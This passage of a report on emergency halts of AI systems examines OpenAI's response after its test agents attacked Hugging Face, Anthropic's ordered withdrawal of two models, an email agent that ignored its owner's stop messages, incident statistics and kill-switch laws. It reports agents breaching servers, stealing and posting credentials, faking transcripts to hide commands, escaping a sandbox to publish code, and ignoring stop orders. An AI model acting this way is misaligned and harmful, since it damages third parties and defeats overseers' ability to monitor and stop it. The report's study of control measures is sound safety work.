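The overlooked checkpoint had little traffic, so a search for unusual activity might not have found it. A list of every place the model's files were stored would have been more reliable. The purchasing company could have a similar gap if a developer kept a test copy of an agent with a working purchasing key. To find such copies, the company should start from its list of keys rather than its list of busy agents.

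OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole model family on July 23, but it does not explain what training and inference remained to stop on July 25. The first report may have been wrong, or the later step may have covered work that the first report left out.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI set two 30-minute limits after the incident. It aims to complete notification within 30 minutes after its AI monitors find something concerning during training or testing. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent page at any hour. These teams then have 30 minutes to conclusively rule out a real problem, or they must pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

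The two limits allow about an hour between detection and a decision. If they had applied to the alert of July 19, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 13:03, well before agents read the secrets at 14:43. However, an hour would have been too long on July 11, during the attack on Hugging Face. Agents first extracted secrets from one of the company's servers at 04:38 and posted working credentials to the message board 26 minutes later. A halt could have prevented this only if the monitors had raised the alarm earlier.

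The rule is stricter than Enbridge's ten-minute rule, which staff treated as satisfied once they had a plausible explanation. But OpenAI has not published a definition of a false alert. On June 27, staff established that the suspicious activity came from a hacking test. A team that counts such a finding as proof of a false alert could make the same decision again.

The rule also depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is building a system to terminate an evaluation automatically if staff do not respond within a short time. Suppose the purchasing company's manager misses one page in five, and a similar system fails one time in 20. If these failures are independent, 1% of severe alerts would go without a response. Automatic termination would not have helped on June 27, because staff responded and decided to let the run continue.

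Tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task are also in development. They address the slowest part of the July halt, which was carrying it out. That took from July 19 to July 29, and the 30-minute limits cover only detection and decision. The tools will need accurate records of what is running, or they could miss another forgotten checkpoint.

OpenAI is also defining who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. In its account, OpenAI does not identify who approved the July 7 restart. It set these rules for itself, separately from the bills that followed the incident. Outside testers later found gaps in its monitoring.

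The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the purchasing company spent $1 million a year running its agents, similar monitoring would cost $200,000. One emergency every ten years, with a preventable loss of $5 million, would cost the company an average of $500,000 a year if it stopped none of them. The monitoring would pay for itself if it let the company stop at least two more emergencies in every five.

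### The pause in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development in response to safety concerns.

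Besides the break-in, another reason was that OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's internal safety framework. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pause development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The pause shows that a company will sometimes accept costly delays to its research. It is weaker evidence about emergency halts, because OpenAI could choose when to pause and no customer's agents depended on the training.

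### A halt that could not undo a publication

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to another model, designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of the reasons. Staff had asked the model to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model and to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then posted its code on GitHub.

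OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Sharing the method did little harm, but leaking a customer list the same way would have been serious, and neither pausing the model nor closing the submission could have made the list private again.

OpenAI restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. The user can then inspect the work and let it continue if it was a false alarm. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

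### What OpenAI's account cannot establish

Almost everything known about the July halt comes from OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators therefore could not confirm that OpenAI had stopped every copy of the model by July 29.

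METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on July 12, in the middle of the attack. By that morning, all the central coordinators METR had identified were gone, and the attack slowed considerably. METR does not know why the runs ended, and OpenAI's timeline has no entry for it. The cause could have been a crash, a time limit or a person. This may have been the most effective stop of the incident, but other companies cannot learn from it without knowing the cause.

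The agents' own records are also unreliable, which is another reason to time a halt from the records of outside services. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out others.

OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But for its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behavior in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this case is weaker evidence of how well it would detect a different incident.

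### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5 for cybersecurity work.

On June 12 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to block all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

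Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the order took effect immediately. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, mentions a 90-minute window, but Anthropic's statements do not confirm this. The first notices appeared that evening:

| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order | – |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access | 3 hours 29 minutes |
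| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 hours 5 minutes |

The times come from IsDown's copies of the two notices, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and may differ from the times when access ended. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services also offered Fable 5, so a complete withdrawal may have required action by three other companies.

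Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. A narrower halt was more practical for Mythos 5, which had few users. On June 26, the government approved its return for a set of US organizations, and four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models.

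It is unclear whether the order responded to a real danger. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and its later tests supported this. According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not give details of its security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). If Anthropic is right, the halt was a spurious trip that affected a product with hundreds of millions of users.

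### What happened to customers' agents

The effect on customers depended on how their software handled a missing model. Users who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's agent chat received an error and had to choose another model manually. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records sustained high error rates in the service that runs GitLab's agents. Netlify, which hosts websites, reported that requests to Fable 5 through its AI gateway were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

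Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, switched its customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, and the agents could keep working. The disruption lasted almost 19 days, according to a copy of Notion's notice in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

Automatically switching to a replacement model is useful in an ordinary outage but could defeat an emergency halt. Suppose the model provider withdraws the purchasing agents' model because the agents have started ordering everything twice. A replacement model might fix the problem, but the duplicate orders will continue if the fault is in the agent software. The company should allow automatic switching only when no halt is in force, and a sample halt should check that agents do not restart on the replacement model.

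A sudden switch can also overload the replacement. IsDown's list of Anthropic outages shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m., a little over an hour after the suspension notice. The list gives no cause, and Opus 4.8 had problems earlier that week too, so the timing is only weak evidence of an overload.

None of these notices includes a count of the tasks agents left unfinished. An agent that lost access to its model halfway through a software change, for example, could have left some files edited and others not. The status pages are also an unreliable guide to when service returned. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before Anthropic made Fable 5 available again.

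Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, with the cloud services to follow as soon as possible. Anthropic had first trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so some agents may now switch models in the middle of a task.

### A personal agent that ignored its owner

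A halt can also fail with just one agent and one owner. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked her personal agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without asking.

Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show the messages Yue sent from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 she told it to stop. At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that she could not stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host".

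Yue thinks the agent lost her original instruction during *compaction*, when agent software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. The setup had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. That could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it ignored four later messages. The software may have held them until the current task finished, or the model may have read them and carried on. The agent later apologized and admitted breaking her instruction, but that does not show which happened.

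Either way, her only way to stop the agent remotely depended on the agent itself. A safer design would send the command to a separate program on the same computer, which could end the agent's processes, or to the email provider, which could revoke the agent's access to the inbox.

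## Incident counts, surveys and laws on who can halt

Yue could stop her agent because she owned the computer it ran on. Often, the people who notice a problem don't control the computer or lack the authority to use that control. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents to find out how common this is, then examined what forty laws, standards and company policies require.

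### How often anything stopped a harmful system

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop the classification rules and dropped another 187 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. The count predates OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5.

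In 972 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Perez includes incidents in this count even if the system was withdrawn later. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a California mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days.

Most of the 241 stops came from institutions. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

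The 80% is not a probability of failure on demand, because the database lists things that went wrong and would seldom include a halt that prevented harm. Many of the systems also had no halt to fail.

### What was missing

Perez judged that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 cases. In 340, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal authority to require a stop or the technology for one did not exist. The table sorts these 632 cases by type of harm and, separately, by how independently the system acted.

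| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from false or damaging information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System was not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisted a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System was an agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

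COMPAS is a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. US courts kept using it for bail and sentencing after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, because no institution had the authority or responsibility to suspend it.

For agents, the technology was usually missing. But Perez's definition of an agent includes self-driving cars and robots, and only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, too few to show what fleets like the purchasing company's usually lack.

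The result for the whole database depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez treated harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a lack of legal authority, even though no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If those 249 counted as missing technology instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to 41%. As a check, Perez reclassified only the cases where the rule settled a disagreement between the models, which lowered the share to 68%.

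Agents were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Permits may partly explain the difference, since many of the agents were vehicles. In 2021, for example, California's regulator suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. The other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

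The two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but they agreed in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled most disagreements with rules fixed in advance. Settling the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to 86%. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed their answer in five, so the models sometimes made the same mistake.

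### What organizations say about their own halts

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people how quickly their organization could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take up to an hour, and 7% thought longer. ISACA's full results, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), show that 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

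The European results were similar. Of 681 respondents, 59% did not know how long a halt would take and 21% said up to half an hour, according to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026).

A respondent who does not know may still work for an organization that can halt its systems quickly, since auditors and privacy specialists would not normally carry out a halt. But the 32% who answered "within an hour" gave opinions rather than measured times. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its test runs. The question also concerned a single AI system, which could be one chatbot, so the answers may be too optimistic for a fleet. ISACA sells courses and credentials in managing AI risk, which gives it an interest in publicizing such gaps.

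Respondents also disagreed about who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. The board or executives were named by 28%, the head of technology by 18% and the head of security by 13%, while 20% did not know. The purchasing company could ask everyone who might be on duty at night both questions, then compare their time estimates with how long a sample halt takes.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

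Seven of the forty laws, standards and policies that Perez examined contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to be able to stop one. They are the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts, a Vietnamese law and a California law on labeling AI content. Several of the enacted laws in the survey are not yet in force.

The proportion depends on what Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation. Counting them as one entry would change the proportion to seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. That criterion would also exclude the EU's "kill functionality" rule for trading algorithms.

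Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system that is already running. The table compares them with two recent US initiatives.

| Rule | Who must be able to halt | Who in government may order it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems must build in a stop for the user's staff | Nobody can order use of that stop, but authorities can order a withdrawal or recall | A finding that the system presents a risk or breaks the rules |
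| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Nobody, as the minister may only recommend a shutdown function | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must suspend or recall a system when necessary | The responsible state agencies | A serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Large AI providers | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a covered incident has occurred |
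| California's executive order | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Not yet decided |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the staff who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Article 26(5) requires a company using such a system to suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. The provider writes those instructions, and Perez points out that the company has no independent way to discover such risks.

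The EU duty can also move to a company less able to carry it out. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one, although the original developer may still run the model. The developer must then cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but mainly to help the new provider show it complies with the Act.

Public authorities in the EU can act against a system on the market, but slowly. A national authority can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The European Commission can also require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

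Laws in California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the model.

California may go further. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch, which was part of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Experts will make recommendations (Ruskin, *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*, 2026). The vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. They would also have had to state the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether it might disrupt critical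 infrastructure.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Other recent proposals to require kill switches include a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean, according to Feldgoise and colleagues.

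Lieu and Moran's bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The purchasing company would be exempt, but the provider of its model might not be. A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop running the model
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
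- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The others are sabotage of a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Duplicate orders that cost $5 million would fall below the damage threshold, but a loss-of-control scenario does not require a minimum amount of damage.

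The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing." Its sponsors presented it as a response to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but that happened during a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied. The government could reply that an attack on another company's servers was no longer part of the test. The bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain why the text does not settle the question.

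After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Each day of disobedience could cost the company up to $20 million, which is about 15 days' revenue for the smallest company covered.

### How the rules compare with those for plants

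IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify, test and repair a plant's shutdown function, while the AI rules mostly require only that a halt function exist.

| Question | Process plants (IEC 61511) | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable must the halt be? | Each function has a target PFD | No target | No target |
| How often must someone test it? | At a specified interval | No interval | No interval |
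| How fast must it act? | In time to prevent the hazardous event | No time limit | Confirmation "as soon as practicable" |
| What is the safe state? | The plant defines it for each function | Required but not defined | Not mentioned |
| What if the halt is broken? | Move to a safe state, or repair it in a set time with other protection in place | No specific rule | A defect corrected within 30 days of discovery is not a violation |
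| How does the system restart? | The plant specifies how to reset the function | No rule | No rule |

The lack of a test interval matters most for a halt that companies seldom use. Suppose a provider's halt develops 0.1 hidden failures a year, like the purchasing company's, and nobody tests or uses it for five years. If the Secretary's order then arrives, there is a 39% chance that the halt is broken. The bill lets the Secretary write detailed rules, which could include tests.

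The 30-day allowance is also looser than the plant rule because the AI system can keep running without other protection.

Perez found that no law in force specifies who may authorize a restart. California's PAUSE Act would have done so, but it was not enacted. If a user expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the bill would have required the operator to silence the chatbot until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

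A plant standard would need changes to suit AI. It is written for a single operator who controls the sensors, logic and valves, but different companies may control an agent's model, software and servers. Perez therefore proposes an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every company needed to carry out a halt.

### Should governments be able to order a halt?

The main argument for letting the government order a halt is that the company bears the burden of halting, while others may suffer most of the harm if the agents keep running. RAND's Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build. Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

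Governments can also weigh the costs badly. Suppose halting a model would cost its provider $10 million and the provider's customers $90 million, and would prevent $1 billion of damage, of which $50 million would fall on the provider. The trigger threshold then depends on whose losses count:

| Who decides | Cost of a needless halt | Loss prevented | Halt if the probability of real danger exceeds |
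|---|---|---|---|
| A provider that counts only its own losses | $10 million | $50 million | 17% |
| Someone who counts everyone's losses | $100 million | $1 billion | 9% |
| An official who overlooks the customers' costs | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |

The provider would wrongly keep the model running at a probability of 12%, and the official would wrongly stop it at 5%. An official who expected blame for disrupting businesses but not for missing a warning could instead wrongly keep it running.

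The June order to Anthropic supports both sides, because it led to a withdrawal within hours but may have been unnecessary. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". A vague legal standard could also let officials punish a company for political reasons.

A government's power to order a halt may be slower and less independent than its supporters hope. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would first have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other officials. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, longer than the ten days OpenAI took to shut down the last known copy of its model. The company would also supply much of the evidence and carry out the halt. DW notes that the bill would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

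The bill would give the company some protection against error by allowing it 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and requiring an answer within five days of the request, but the company would have to obey in the meantime. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the Secretary had to rule on it, and longer if the company went to court. Perez recommends that orders identify the activity to stop, give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the government shows they are still necessary. The bill sets no expiry date or restart conditions for orders.

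When more people can order a halt, impostors have more people to imitate. An AI provider should therefore verify any order through a channel its agents cannot reach, just as an agent should check who sent a stop message.

Halting a widely used model can also harm people who depend on it, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses. The bill would have the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and whether to require a switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorizing payments. This would reduce the harm from every halt, whether a company or a government ordered it.

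Companies can prepare without waiting for a law. Some already write kill-switch provisions into their contracts with AI vendors, according to TechTarget. The purchasing company's contract could require the model provider to halt the company's agents within 15 minutes of a verified request, take part in the company's yearly exercise, and warn the company before switching the agents to another model.
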